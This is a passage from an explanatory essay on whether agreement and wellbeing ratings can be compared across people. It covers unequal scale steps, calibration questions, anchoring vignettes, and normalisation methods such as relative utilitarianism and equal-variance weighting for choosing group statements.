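The steps come out mildly unequal under every method, but which steps are larger depends on the method. Each method has a weakness: people may not follow an instruction to use equal steps, they may not know how they space their own answers, and judging height or weight, which have real units, differs from judging a life. Kaiser and Lepinteur argue that four such different methods are unlikely to share a strong bias towards equal steps, so they call a C below 0.15 plausible and one above 0.3 implausible.

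They then looked for respacings that would overturn published findings about wellbeing. They reproduced 73 papers from leading economics journals, with 28,522 estimates of how factors such as income or unemployment relate to people's ratings. If any order-preserving spacing is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that a factor that seemed to raise wellbeing seems to lower it. If only spacings with a C below 0.15 are allowed, 18% of the estimates can change sign.

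Most of these estimates are for background variables that the papers did not report. The findings behind the papers' conclusions were less likely to be reversed. Among those significant at the 5% level, plausible respacings reversed almost none. A finding holds under every possible respacing if it passes a regression version of the same dominance test.

Effect sizes were much less stable. Economists often divide the effect of unemployment by the effect of income to estimate how much money would compensate someone for losing a job. Plausible adjustments to the spacing between rating steps can change this ratio tenfold. The findings therefore support using ratings to find the direction of an effect much more than to compare the sizes of effects.

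### From life satisfaction to agreement

Ratings of feelings also predict what people do. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) followed people over time and compared their ratings with what they call "get-me-out-of-here" actions. Across several areas of life and countries, the likelihood of such an action changed steadily in one direction as ratings rose. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe this relationship as nearly linear for satisfaction with jobs, housing and health.

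This is good evidence that the order of the answers means something. It is weaker evidence for equal steps, because equal changes in the chance of leaving a job needn't reflect equal changes in satisfaction. Leaving also depends on what else is available. Comparable evidence for agreement ratings would show that people who rate a statement higher are more likely to sign it, vote for it or defend it later. Bakker and colleagues collected ratings but no data on such actions.

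The measurements of C don't transfer directly either. They come from numbered scales for life satisfaction, height and weight, and people may naturally treat numbers as evenly spaced. Bakker and colleagues' participants instead chose among seven worded answers that change from disagreement to agreement in the middle. Only about 5% of their ratings of bare policy proposals were "neutral". Perhaps few people were undecided, or perhaps "neutral" covers only a narrow band of opinion. The ratings fit both explanations, and the second would mean the steps are unequal.

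The evidence on published findings applies somewhat better to agreement ratings. Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 16 papers that used scales for matters such as trust, attitudes to risk and political preferences, with 23,104 estimates, and found similar rates of reversal. Political preferences are close to what an agreement scale measures. But the typical sample in the wellbeing papers had around 20,000 observations, and the statistically strongest findings held up best, whereas a narrow lead among five people has neither a large sample nor strong statistical support.

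In the running example, slightly unequal steps are enough to change the result. A and B tie if, for everyone, the bottom step is worth 1.24 points, the top step 0.62 and each of the others 1.03. That spacing has a C of about 0.08, lower than all four estimates, and B wins if the steps become any more unequal in the same way. The result also depends on which steps are larger. The lower steps were larger in the comparison of instructed and uninstructed participants, which would favour B, but the top steps were larger in the height ratings, which would favour A.

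## How differently do people use the same rating scale?

The unequal steps that produced a tie between A and B were the same for Joan, Karl and Lena. But each person may also use the scale in their own way.

A response style is a habit of answering rating questions in a certain way, regardless of their content. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) list the four that researchers study most in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. Acquiescence is a tendency to give high ratings, which on an agreement scale means tending to agree with any statement. Disacquiescence is a tendency to give low ratings. Extreme responding is a preference for the end points of the scale, and midpoint responding is a preference for the middle.

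The model of scale use from the first section, 4 + s + k·v, can represent all four with the shift s and the stretch k. In the table, five people hold the same views of three statements:

| Habit | Liked | Neutral | Disliked | Shift s | Stretch k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tends to agree | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tends to disagree | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chooses end points | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
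| Chooses the middle | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The match is only approximate. Someone who only answers 1, 4 or 7 gives mild and strong approval the same rating, and no value of k can recover the difference. Someone who tends to agree can't go above 7, so their ratings also bunch together near the top.

### Telling a habit from an opinion

Suppose Lena rates ten statements about traffic and all her answers lie between 3 and 5. She may avoid strong answers, or she may have mild views about traffic. Her ratings fit both explanations equally well, so we need other information to choose between them.

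Benjamin and colleagues describe two older ways of dealing with this. One uses only the ratings, for example by rescaling everybody's answers to have the same average and spread. That rescaling removes real differences of opinion along with the habits. The other adds control questions on unrelated subjects. If Lena avoids strong answers there too, the researcher concludes that she does so out of habit.

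Control questions work only if they have nothing in common with the main question except how people use the scale. Benjamin and colleagues think this will rarely be true for life satisfaction, which is related to most things surveys measure. Political opinions have a similar problem. Someone may agree with statements about policing, schools and vaccination because they trust the government, and a researcher could mistake that trust for acquiescence.

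Psychologists also word half of their questions the other way round. This exposes a habit of agreeing, as when someone agrees both that speed limits should fall and that they should stay as they are. Reversed wording doesn't remove the stretch, and averaging over the two wordings removes the shift only if the shift is the same for both. Benjamin and colleagues know of no test of whether it is.

### Rating things that are the same for everyone

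Benjamin and colleagues instead use calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. On one screen, people see three grey circles and rate how dark each one is, from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). Everybody sees the same circles, so if one person rates a circle 50 and another rates it 65, the difference comes from how they use the scale or from random error.

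The main survey had 18 of these questions in sets of three. Nine were visual, and people rated the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of regions on an invented continent. The researchers avoided properties with a natural unit, such as the percentage of a circle that is shaded, and properties that seem good or bad. The other nine were vignettes, or short descriptions of a situation. People imagined, for instance, having a better or worse memory and rated that part of their life.

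The researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Of the 5,970 people who finished the survey, 3,358 answered the main demographic questions and passed the quality checks. They also rated 33 aspects of their own wellbeing on the same scale.

People who gave the shapes higher ratings also tended to rate their own wellbeing higher, and people who spread their ratings of the shapes more widely tended to spread their wellbeing ratings more widely too. Both correlations were only 0.12, but the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with how satisfied someone is, so the natural explanation is a general habit in how each person uses rating scales. For the vignettes, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.46. These may be higher because people use the scale in more similar ways for vignettes and for their own lives, or because they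 fill the gaps in a vignette with their own circumstances, which would raise the correlations even without a general habit.

To estimate one person's scale use, the researchers compare that person's ratings with the average ratings of everybody in the sample. Suppose three circles have average ratings of 30, 50 and 70, and Lena rates them 25, 55 and 85. Her ratings rise by 1.5 points whenever the average rises by one, so her stretch is 1.5. To find her shift, we have to choose a point on the scale. Where the average is 60 she would answer 70, which makes her shift 10 points, although she rates the lightest circle lower than other people do. The full model is

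rating − c = shift + stretch × (average rating − c) + error,

where c is the point at which people's shifts and stretches are uncorrelated. In this sample c was 59.9.

### How large the differences are

The shift had a standard deviation of 7.9 points on the scale from 0 to 100, or about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7 if the proportions are the same. The stretch averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so about 95% of people were between 0.4 and 1.6. Someone whose stretch is one standard deviation above the average spreads the same views 1.8 times as widely as someone one standard deviation below it, so the first person's views count 1.8 times as much when ratings are added.

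In the running example, A has the highest sum as long as one of Lena's points is worth less than two of Joan's or Karl's. The researchers assume that stretches follow a bell curve. In about one in eight pairs of people drawn at random from that curve, one person stretches more than twice as much as the other, so differences this large are not rare.

Random error was larger than either habit. A single rating moved by about 16 points for reasons unrelated to the person's usual scale use, such as a careless movement of the slider. It moved by another 7 points because people judged the same thing differently. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in one person's estimated stretch was 0.27, almost as large as the real variation between people.

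For this reason, Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting each person's ratings separately. They instead correct averages, variances and correlations over the whole sample, where the errors matter less. A group of five people choosing a statement can't rely on whole-sample corrections, because it has to know whose ratings need correcting. We can learn much more from the survey about how widely people differ than about which member of a group uses the scale unusually.

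As a check, the researchers asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and, elsewhere in the survey, to give it in feet and inches. For each additional standard deviation of height in feet and inches, ratings were 0.49 standard deviations higher before the adjustment and 0.85 higher after it. A perfect match would give 1. For weight, the figure rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The adjustment removes random error as well as differences in scale use, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

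Random error can matter more than differences in scale use. The variance of people's life satisfaction fell from 662 to 274 after the adjustment, and Benjamin and colleagues attribute roughly four fifths of such reductions to random error and one fifth to scale use.

### Who uses the scale differently, and for how long

Some of the habits go with people's circumstances. The researchers compared people who were alike on the other characteristics they had measured:

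- People who attend religious services more than once a week had a shift about 3 points higher and a stretch about 0.2 lower than people who never attend.
- Unemployed people had a stretch 0.13 higher than people in full-time work.
- Married people had a shift 1.2 points higher and a stretch 0.06 lower than unmarried people.
- College graduates had a shift 0.9 points higher than people without a degree, although the evidence for this difference is weaker. Their stretch was about the same.

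Based on these figures, adding up ratings would give frequent churchgoers about a fifth less weight than people who never attend, even if both groups felt equally strongly.

The result for graduates also shows why the spread of someone's ratings is a poor measure of extreme responding. Graduates' calibration ratings were less spread out than other people's, but their stretch was hardly different. Random errors also widen the spread, and graduates probably made smaller ones.

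All the demographic characteristics together explained only 7% of the variation in shift and 14% of the variation in stretch. Most of the variation is between people of the same age, income and education, so a designer can't remove it by adjusting for group membership. Benjamin and colleagues say that earlier research shows few consistent patterns in which groups have which response styles, probably because the samples and control variables differ.

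There is some evidence that people learn these habits from their surroundings. Márquez-Padilla and Álvarez (2018) found that a country's school pass mark is related to the average wellbeing its people report. Benjamin and colleagues take this as a sign that both reflect local norms about using a scale, although their own survey covered only one country.

When 2,472 respondents answered the 18 calibration questions a second time, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variance in stretch persisted, compared with 55% of the variance in shift. How widely people spread their answers therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, while how high they answer depends partly on when they are asked.

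People's rating habits vary by subject. In a longer survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions about 60 subjects. General habits accounted for about three fifths of the differences in scale use, and the rest depended on the subject. The same people also answered wellbeing questions on eight commonly used scales, some with only two or three answers. Those who gave high calibration ratings tended to give high answers on all eight, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.54. The habits therefore aren't limited to a slider with 101 positions, but none of these questions asked about agreement with a political text.

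### What the method assumes

These estimates rest on four assumptions:

- One person's ratings are a straight-line function of another's. When the researchers plotted the average ratings of one demographic group against those of another, the correlations were between 0.95 and 1.
- A calibration question presents the same thing to everyone. Even a grey circle may not, because some screens are brighter than others.
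- On average, people use the scale for calibration questions as they do for the questions of interest.
- Random errors are unrelated to people's stretch, their wellbeing and their demographic characteristics.

The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy together with the second. Vignettes about life satisfaction should reveal how people use a life satisfaction scale, but people may imagine the lives differently. Questions about circles are harder to misread, but they can reveal only general habits of scale use. Benjamin and colleagues describe this trade-off and suggest a possible way around it, which is to find a group of topics on which people use the scale much as they do for the question of interest, and then look for calibration questions on those topics that are less open to bias.

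Two economists reviewed the paper in 2025 for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. Both praised the method. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, asked for more diverse and reliable samples. Alberto Prati, in his comments in The Unjournal's *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, was more concerned that large surveys have room for two or three calibration questions at most, and that nobody knows how well the correction works with so few. The researchers replied that they would consider this when revising the paper.

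In his 2026 comments on the paper, Kaiser asks whether different calibration questions would change the results. If they did, that would cast doubt on the assumption that everybody perceives the questions alike. He also asks whether the findings hold in poorer countries and in traditional surveys. He adds that even if everybody uses a scale in the same way, its steps may be unequal.

### Anchoring vignettes

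Calibration questions build on a method that King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon proposed in 2004. People rate their own situation and then use the same scale to rate the situation of someone in a vignette. Suppose Mark and Nina both rate their own life satisfaction 6 out of 10. They then read about Christina, who has a well-paid job she finds meaningless and close friends she seldom sees. Mark rates her life 5 and Nina rates it 7. If they picture Christina's life the same way, Mark is more satisfied than Christina and Nina is less satisfied than Christina, so Mark is better off than Nina even though both rated themselves 6.

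This conclusion requires two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call vignette equivalence, is that Mark and Nina perceive Christina's life in the same way, apart from random error. The second, called response consistency, is that each of them uses the scale for Christina as they do for themselves.

Benjamin and colleagues report that the economist Angus Deaton doubted the first assumption. People differ in how well they can imagine another life, and they may fill in missing details from their own. The researchers found some indirect evidence that people fill in details this way. In one survey, they told people to assume that everything the vignette left out was the same as in their own lives. In another, they asked about other people's lives without this instruction. The vignette ratings were related to people's ratings of their own wellbeing almost equally strongly in both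 surveys, so the researchers suspect that people fill the gaps from their own lives even without being told to.

Deaton also pointed out a way to test response consistency. If a vignette describes a person's own situation, they should rate it the same as their own life.

A simple partial test of vignette equivalence is whether people rank the vignettes in the same order. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing, tried this in a pilot with 128 people in the UK. Half read three vignettes from an earlier study, mostly about outward facts such as income, marriage and back pain. The other half read new ones, including Christina's, with more detail about how the person felt. In the first group, 78% ranked the lives in the intended order, compared with 100% in the second.

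Describing feelings seems to help, but agreement on the order of the vignettes is a weak result. Mark and Nina could agree that Christina is more satisfied than one person and less satisfied than another and still disagree about how satisfied she is. The Happier Lives Institute plans to use a stricter test in a larger survey, checking whether characteristics such as income or health relate differently to the ratings of different vignettes. A difference in scale use should affect all the vignettes in a regular way. If richer people rate only the vignette about money troubles lower, they probably imagine that life differently.

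People can disagree widely about the vignettes. Angelini and colleagues (2014) used them to correct comparisons of life satisfaction between European countries, and the correction removed the gap between Denmark and France. One of their vignettes describes John, a widower of 63 with heart problems, little spare money and a family that visits often. About 30% of Germans judged him satisfied or very satisfied, and about 30% judged him dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. These people probably disagree about John's life, rather than agreeing about it and meaning opposite things by "satisfied". If so, a correction that treats their whole disagreement as a difference in scale use will introduce new errors.

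### A calibration question for political agreement

To correct agreement ratings in the same way, we would need texts that everybody agrees with to the same degree. We can't simply ask for people's own views, because those differ. Everyone accepts statements such as "roads should be safe", but most people would answer 7 to them. Benjamin and colleagues avoided extreme levels because answers at the end of a scale hide how far people would have gone. We would also need at least two questions at different levels to separate a shift from a stretch.

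One possibility is a vignette about somebody else's opinion:

*Amira wants a limit of 20 miles an hour outside schools. She would leave other roads as they are. How strongly does she agree that towns should lower their speed limits?*

Two more vignettes could describe someone who opposes any change and someone who wants the lower limit on every street. The three vignettes should produce low, middle and high ratings. But drivers who dislike speed limits may see Amira as their opponent and rate her agreement 6, while campaigners may see her as half-hearted and rate it 4. The gap between the answers would then reflect the respondents' politics, which the question was supposed to leave out. The answers also reveal how respondents use the scale only if they describe Amira's view on their own scale, rather than guess which box she would tick.

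The pilot on life satisfaction suggests describing Amira's attitude directly. If the vignette said that she "somewhat agrees", everybody would understand it the same way, but they would also copy the label into their answer. So the description has to make the strength of her view clear without using the words of the scale.

Ratings of where somebody stands may be easier to calibrate than ratings of agreement. Benjamin and colleagues mention a line of research, going back to Aldrich and McKelvey in 1977, in which people place the same political candidates on a scale. A candidate's actual position is the same whoever judges it, so the placements work like calibration questions. The models allow for both a shift and a stretch in how each person uses the scale. A consensus system could ask participants how far a draft statement goes towards banning something. The answers would calibrate how they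 use a scale of positions, but they may use a scale of agreement differently.

Visual questions could use the same agreement labels, as in "How much do you agree that this circle is dark?" They would avoid political disagreement and might detect a preference for the end points, but would probably miss a tendency to agree with a text out of politeness to its author. A designer could use several kinds of question and check whether the same people are high raters or wide raters on each. If the results differed, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

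### Why people might use the scale alike

There is also an argument that people's ratings should be roughly comparable without any correction. Someone who answers a survey usually wants to be understood. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative, with speakers giving listeners what they need to work out the meaning. People answering on a 0 to 10 happiness scale have to work out what the end points stand for and how far apart the steps are, and a cooperative person will try to interpret both as other people would.

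People can interpret a rating scale in the same way without speaking to each other if one interpretation stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station. On a rating scale, equal steps stand out because familiar measures such as length and weight have them, and because unequal steps could be spaced in endless ways. The natural end points are the happiest and the unhappiest that people get in real life. If everybody makes these choices, a 7 means the same thing for all of them.

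Several findings fit this account. Oswald (2008) found that people's ratings of their own height rise roughly in a straight line with their measured height, so people seem to use equal steps when their ratings can be checked against a measurement. In 2018 the polling company YouGov asked people in the United States and the UK to rate how positive or negative various words are, from 0 to 10. The average for "good" was 7.08 in the United States and 6.92 in the UK, and the averages for many other words also differed by only a fraction of a point. Helliwell, Bonikowska and Shiplett (2016) studied immigrants to Canada from more than 100 countries and found that their life satisfaction resembled that of other Canadians, wherever they came from. If the immigrants had brought different ways of using the scale with them, we would expect their answers to differ more.

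These findings don't rule out differences between individuals. Two countries can have the same average for "good" while people within each country disagree, and some respondents gave even the strongest words a 5. The immigrants may have learned the local way of answering along with the language. A small study of American students by Steffel and Oppenheimer (2009) found that people compared their happiness with their own past rather than with other people's, which would give each of them different end points.

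The argument is weaker for agreement than for happiness. Joan may take "strongly agree" to mean that she has no reservations about a statement, while Lena reserves it for causes she would march for. Both uses are sensible, and neither is the obvious choice, as Grand Central Station is. Joan will therefore choose the end of the scale more often than Lena, even though both are trying to cooperate.

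Defenders of comparability don't need everybody to use the scale identically. The Happier Lives Institute notes that random differences in scale use average out in large samples, and that known biases are typically too small to change the direction of an effect. That makes the usual practice reasonable for a national survey. In a group of five, a person with a stretch of 1.6 and another with 0.4 don't average out, because each may hold a different view of the statements. Benjamin and colleagues' estimates are therefore compatible with both rough comparability between large groups and serious distortion in small ones.

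### Is the shift or the stretch larger?

A shift is measured in points and a stretch is a multiplier, so we can compare their effects only at a particular place on the scale. A stretch has no effect at the centre and a growing effect further out. With a centre of about 60 and the standard deviations that Benjamin and colleagues report, typical differences in stretch and shift move a rating equally at about 27 points from the centre. On a scale from 1 to 7, the shift therefore affects ratings more between about 3.0 and 6.2, and the stretch affects them more outside that range. If we count only the part of each habit that lasted seven weeks, the range narrows to between about 3.3 and 5.9.

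For most single ratings, then, shift probably matters more than stretch. Stretch matters more when we compare someone's ratings of two statements, because shift moves both ratings equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. If a person with average stretch would rate two statements three points apart, someone whose stretch is one standard deviation above average would rate them 3.9 points apart, and someone one standard deviation below would rate them 2.1 points apart. These figures come from American adults rating circles, lines and imagined lives on a slider, and the stretch could be larger or smaller when people rate their agreement with a political statement.

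## Can normalisation put ratings on a common scale?

Calibration questions take time, and they may not reveal how people rate political texts. Normalisation uses only the ratings the group has already given. It rescales each person's ratings by the same rule before combining them, so that everyone's ratings have, for example, the same average and spread. The psychologists Fischer and Milfont describe this as common practice among researchers concerned about response styles.

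### What each recipe removes

In the table, r is a person's rating of one statement, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all that person's ratings. The lowest, highest and total also refer to that person's ratings.

| Recipe | Formula | Removes shift? | Removes stretch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | r − m | Yes | No |
| Divide by the standard deviation | r / σ | No | Yes, from the gaps between ratings |
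| Do both | (r − m) / σ | Yes | Yes |
| Stretch the range to 0–1 | (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Yes | Yes |
| Make the ratings sum to one | r / total | No | No |

The model of scale use from the first section explains most of these answers. If a rating is 4 + s + k·v, the person's mean is 4 + s + k·v̄, where v̄ is the average of their views. Subtracting the mean leaves k·(v − v̄), which removes the shift s. The standard deviation of the ratings is k times the standard deviation of the views, so dividing by it cancels k. The result expresses each view in units of that person's own spread of views. If one person really holds stronger views than another, the division removes that difference too.

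When everybody rates every statement, subtracting each person's mean rating never changes which statement has the highest sum. It helps when people rate only some of the statements, since a statement can otherwise score well because generous raters happened to see it. It can also change which statement has the highest minimum. For Joan, Karl and Lena, that statement changes from C to B. Choosing the highest minimum now protects whoever falls furthest below their own average, who may not be the least satisfied person.

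The last recipe comes from fields where zero has a clear meaning, such as getting nothing in a division of goods. On a 1–7 scale, it can make the totals less accurate. Suppose Mark rates three statements 6, 4 and 2. Nina holds the opposite views equally strongly but answers one point higher, so she rates them 3, 5 and 7. Each statement's raw total is 9. Once each person's ratings are scaled to sum to one, the totals are 0.70, 0.67 and 0.63, and Mark's favourite wins because Nina's ratings are divided by a larger sum.

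In the running example, C wins under this recipe. Lena's ratings total 7 and Joan's total 17, so one of Lena's points counts for about 2.4 of Joan's. Subtracting each person's lowest rating before dividing by the total solves the problem, and A then wins. A also has the highest sum if we instead divide each person's ratings by their standard deviation or rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

### One strong preference against two weak ones

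Suppose one person gives statement G a 7 and statement H a 1, while two others each give G a 3 and H a 4. The group then considers a third statement, J, which everybody rates 1.

| Statement | Ratings | Raw total | 0–1 total, G and H only | 0–1 total, with J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 7, 3, 3 | **13** | 1 | **2.33** |
| H | 1, 4, 4 | 9 | **2** | 2 |
| J | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | | 0 |

With two statements, stretching the range gives 1 to each person's favourite and 0 to the other. Adding the normalised ratings is then a majority vote, which H wins by two to one. The first person's gap of six points counts the same as a gap of one. This corrects a distortion if she just likes to use the end points, but it discards the information the group wanted from ratings if she drives for a living and the other two seldom drive.

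Adding J makes G win again, although J has no chance of winning and nobody has changed their mind about G or H. The second and third people rate J 1, which becomes their lowest rating, so the normalised gap between their 3 and their 4 shrinks from 1 to a third. If they had rated J 2, G and H would tie, and if they had rated it 3, H would still win. Dividing by the standard deviation produces the same reversal.

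If a language model drafts the candidates, a few extra drafts that some members strongly dislike will shrink the gaps between those members' normalised ratings of the serious candidates. Whoever controls the drafting can therefore change people's influence without changing their original ratings.

### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call the sum of utilities on a 0–1 scale relative utilitarianism. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Kenneth Arrow credited the normalisation to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, apparently from conversation. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which in their version lets the group's ranking respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another.

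They defend the change with a quotation saying that the strength of a preference between two options can be seen only by comparing both with other options, as Lena's ratings illustrated earlier. On this view, J provides evidence that the second and third people regard G and H as nearly equal. Schlag (2023) similarly argues that context matters, and weakens Arrow's restrictions so that the ranking can depend on it.

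The utilities in this theory come from choices between lotteries. The second person's normalised ratings are 2/3 for G, 1 for H and 0 for J. If these were lottery utilities, she would be indifferent between getting G for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of H and a one-third chance of J. Nobody asked her about such a lottery, and the fact that her rating of 3 for G is two thirds of the way from 1 to 4 doesn't establish that she would be indifferent. The case for relative utilitarianism therefore covers agreement ratings only if the steps between ratings match people's attitudes to such lotteries.

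Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine a planner who follows the usual rules for choosing between lotteries and respects unanimous preferences. The planner can increase one person's chance of getting their favourite option instead of their least favourite, at the price of reducing another person's chance in the same way. How much of one chance is worth how much of the other? Börgers and Choo show that the exchange must be one for one if it meets three conditions:

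- It depends only on the preferences of the two people involved.
- It doesn't change when people revise their views of redundant options, meaning options that everybody regards as equivalent to some lottery over the rest.
- It treats people alike.

Their proof also requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so a group of five would need more than 30 statements. They say the factor of six is there for purely mathematical reasons. They also say their conditions describe a planner's choices and don't show how anyone ought to compare people.

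Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, defend the comparison as an ethical choice. They start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person and the group follow the rules of expected utility, and the group respects unanimous preferences, the group must maximise a weighted sum of people's lottery utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so Karni and Weymark add that if two people disagree about two options with equal strength, and everyone else is indifferent, the group should be indifferent too. This makes the weights equal if we measure strength of preference on the 0–1 scale.

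The argument depends mostly on that proviso. Sen and Weymark had earlier objected that lottery utilities are only one way of representing preferences, so their sum needn't be a sum of wellbeing. Karni and Weymark accept that someone has to choose the scale on ethical grounds. They acknowledge that their scale treats people as equally capable of wellbeing even if people aren't, and they cite Robbins in support. So the theory gives a reason to count the first person's six-point gap the same as the others' one-point gaps, but it doesn't show that the three people care equally.

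### Equal variance as an equal say

Equal ranges may be the wrong way to give everybody an equal say. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for equal variances, which means dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and must weigh theories with different units, but they treat comparisons between people as formally the same problem.

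Sen suggested in 1970 that the 0–1 scale was only one of several even-handed options. Another is to give each person's worst option 0 and make their utilities sum to one. If everyone rates the same number of options, this amounts to dividing by the distance between each person's mean and lowest ratings. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that this method treats mirror-image views unequally. Joan's ratings of 7, 6 and 4 are the mirror image of Lena's 1, 2 and 4, but the distance is 1.67 for Joan and 1.33 for Lena, so each of Lena's points counts 1.25 times as much as Joan's. If we use the distance between the mean and the highest rating instead, Joan's points count more. Equalising either the ranges or the variances treats mirror-image views equally.

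They object to equal ranges because a range depends only on the two extremes. Suppose one person rates six statements 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 and 1, and another rates them 7, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Both have a range of 6, so converting to a 0–1 scale divides both people's gaps by 6. The first person then has a gap of 1 in nine of the 15 possible pairs of statements, while the second has one in a single pair. The first person will usually have more influence over which statement wins. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 3 for the first person and 1.7 for the second, narrows the first person's gaps relative to the second's.

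Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then give two formal accounts of an equal say. In the first, a person who is indifferent between all the options has no say, and a person's say grows with the distance between their ratings and indifference. If we plot each person's ratings of G and H as a point, the first person is at (7, 1), about 4.2 from the nearest point of indifference, (4, 4). The others are at (3, 4), only 0.7 from (3.5, 3.5). Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. If we instead measure distance by the largest deviation from indifference, the same argument supports equal ranges.

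Their second account uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we increase one person's weight slightly, knowing nothing about what the others want. The chance that this changes the result from one statement to another is proportional to the gap between that person's ratings of the two, because a wider gap moves the totals further. If everybody should have the same chance of changing the result, we should equalise the average gap. But people also gain more from changing the result when their gap is wide, so their expected benefit, the chance multiplied by the gain, is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap over all pairs is proportional to the variance.

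Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer equal variance because it is the only method that both accounts can support. The second account is partly circular, however, because it measures people's gains on the scale it is meant to justify. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require only that the same scale be used to choose the option and to measure the gain. In the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, one of their collaborators says that in a certain sense the search for a principled normalisation failed.

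Variance also has the weakness that it changes when the list contains near-copies of a statement, which language models readily produce. With G, H and J on the list, G wins after we divide by the standard deviation. If we add three copies of G with the same ratings, H beats G. The copies reduce the standard deviation of the second and third people's ratings from 1.25 to 0.90, which widens the gaps between their normalised ratings, while the first person's standard deviation stays at 2.83. On the 0–1 scale, copies make no difference because they don't change anyone's highest or lowest rating.

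### Normalising over more than the candidates

All these recipes can produce inconsistent choices if we apply them afresh to each list. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with an example that we can turn into ratings by ten people:

| Number of people | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Three | 4 | 6 | 2 |

When only two statements are on the list, every method that removes both shift and stretch reduces to a majority vote. Y then beats X by seven votes to three, Z beats Y by seven to three, and X beats Z by six to four. With all three statements, the 0–1 totals for X, Y and Z are 4.5, 5 and 5.5, so Z wins, but it would lose to X if Y were withdrawn. The raw totals of 38, 40 and 42 keep the statements in the same order even if one is withdrawn.

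Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to set each theory's scale once, using all the choices a person might face. They call this broad normalisation, as opposed to narrow normalisation, which sets the scale separately for each choice. Broad normalisation avoids the cycles and lets some choices matter more to one party than to another.

For a group, this could mean asking everybody to rate a large, fixed set of statements on many subjects. Suppose each of the three people who rated G and H has a standard deviation of 2 on that set. Dividing by it gives the first person a gap of 3 in favour of G and the others gaps of 0.5 each in favour of H, so G wins whether or not J is on the list. If the first person's standard deviation is 3 and the others' is 0.4, the gaps are 2 and 2.5, and H wins by 5 to 2. G wins if the first person's standard deviation is less than three times the others'.

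Unlike calibration questions, the questions in the fixed set needn't have the same true answer for everybody. But normalising over the set does require people's views to be equally strong on average across it, so someone who cares deeply about most political questions would lose influence on all of them. Whoever chooses the set also decides whose opinions will look extreme. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that broad normalisation is much harder to apply than narrow normalisation. They answer that they want to know which choice is right, and that people may need a different procedure for making that choice.

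### Exaggeration and guarantees

Researchers who study voting and fair division with computers often assume normalised utilities without discussion. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) lists seven reasons for the assumption. Some restate the arguments about an equal say. Normalisation gives each voter one unit of utility to spread over the options, like a single vote. It also stops the sum of utilities from favouring whoever reports the largest numbers, and the minimum from being set by whoever reports the smallest.

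Large utility numbers can result merely from the choice of units. Piacquadio (2016), in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, describes two analysts who estimate the same preferences for two people and maximise the same sum, but recommend different policies because one measures spending in dollars and the other in thousands of dollars. Using dollars increases one person's weight tenfold relative to the other's. The change of units multiplies each person's utility by a constant, so 0–1 normalisation would remove its effect.

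Aziz also argues that normalisation stops people from trivially manipulating the result by multiplying all their numbers by a thousand. The agreement scale already limits this because nobody can answer above 7. Other kinds of exaggeration still work. With G, H and J on the list, G wins by 2.33 to 2. If the second person lowers her rating of G from 3 to 1, G's total falls to 1.67 and H wins. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and avoids a dictator is immune to lying.

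The reason that Aziz presents as new doesn't require comparing different people's utilities. If a statement achieves 90% of the highest possible normalised total, no other statement can make somebody better off and nobody worse off after everyone's utility from that other statement is reduced by 10%. Otherwise, the other statement's total before the reduction would exceed the maximum. Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant changes both sides of that person's comparison by the same factor, so the guarantee holds whatever people's true units are.

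This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't favour normalised ratings over raw ones. The same proof works for any sum with positive weights, provided that utilities have a meaningful zero. If a statement has the highest raw total, no other candidate can be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Normalisation also doesn't give the sum all the fairness properties of the product. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025) studied rules that divide indivisible goods by adding up some function of each person's utility. Of these rules, only the product guarantees that, among three or more people with normalised utilities, nobody prefers another person's share after we remove one item from it.

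### Six ratings are not many

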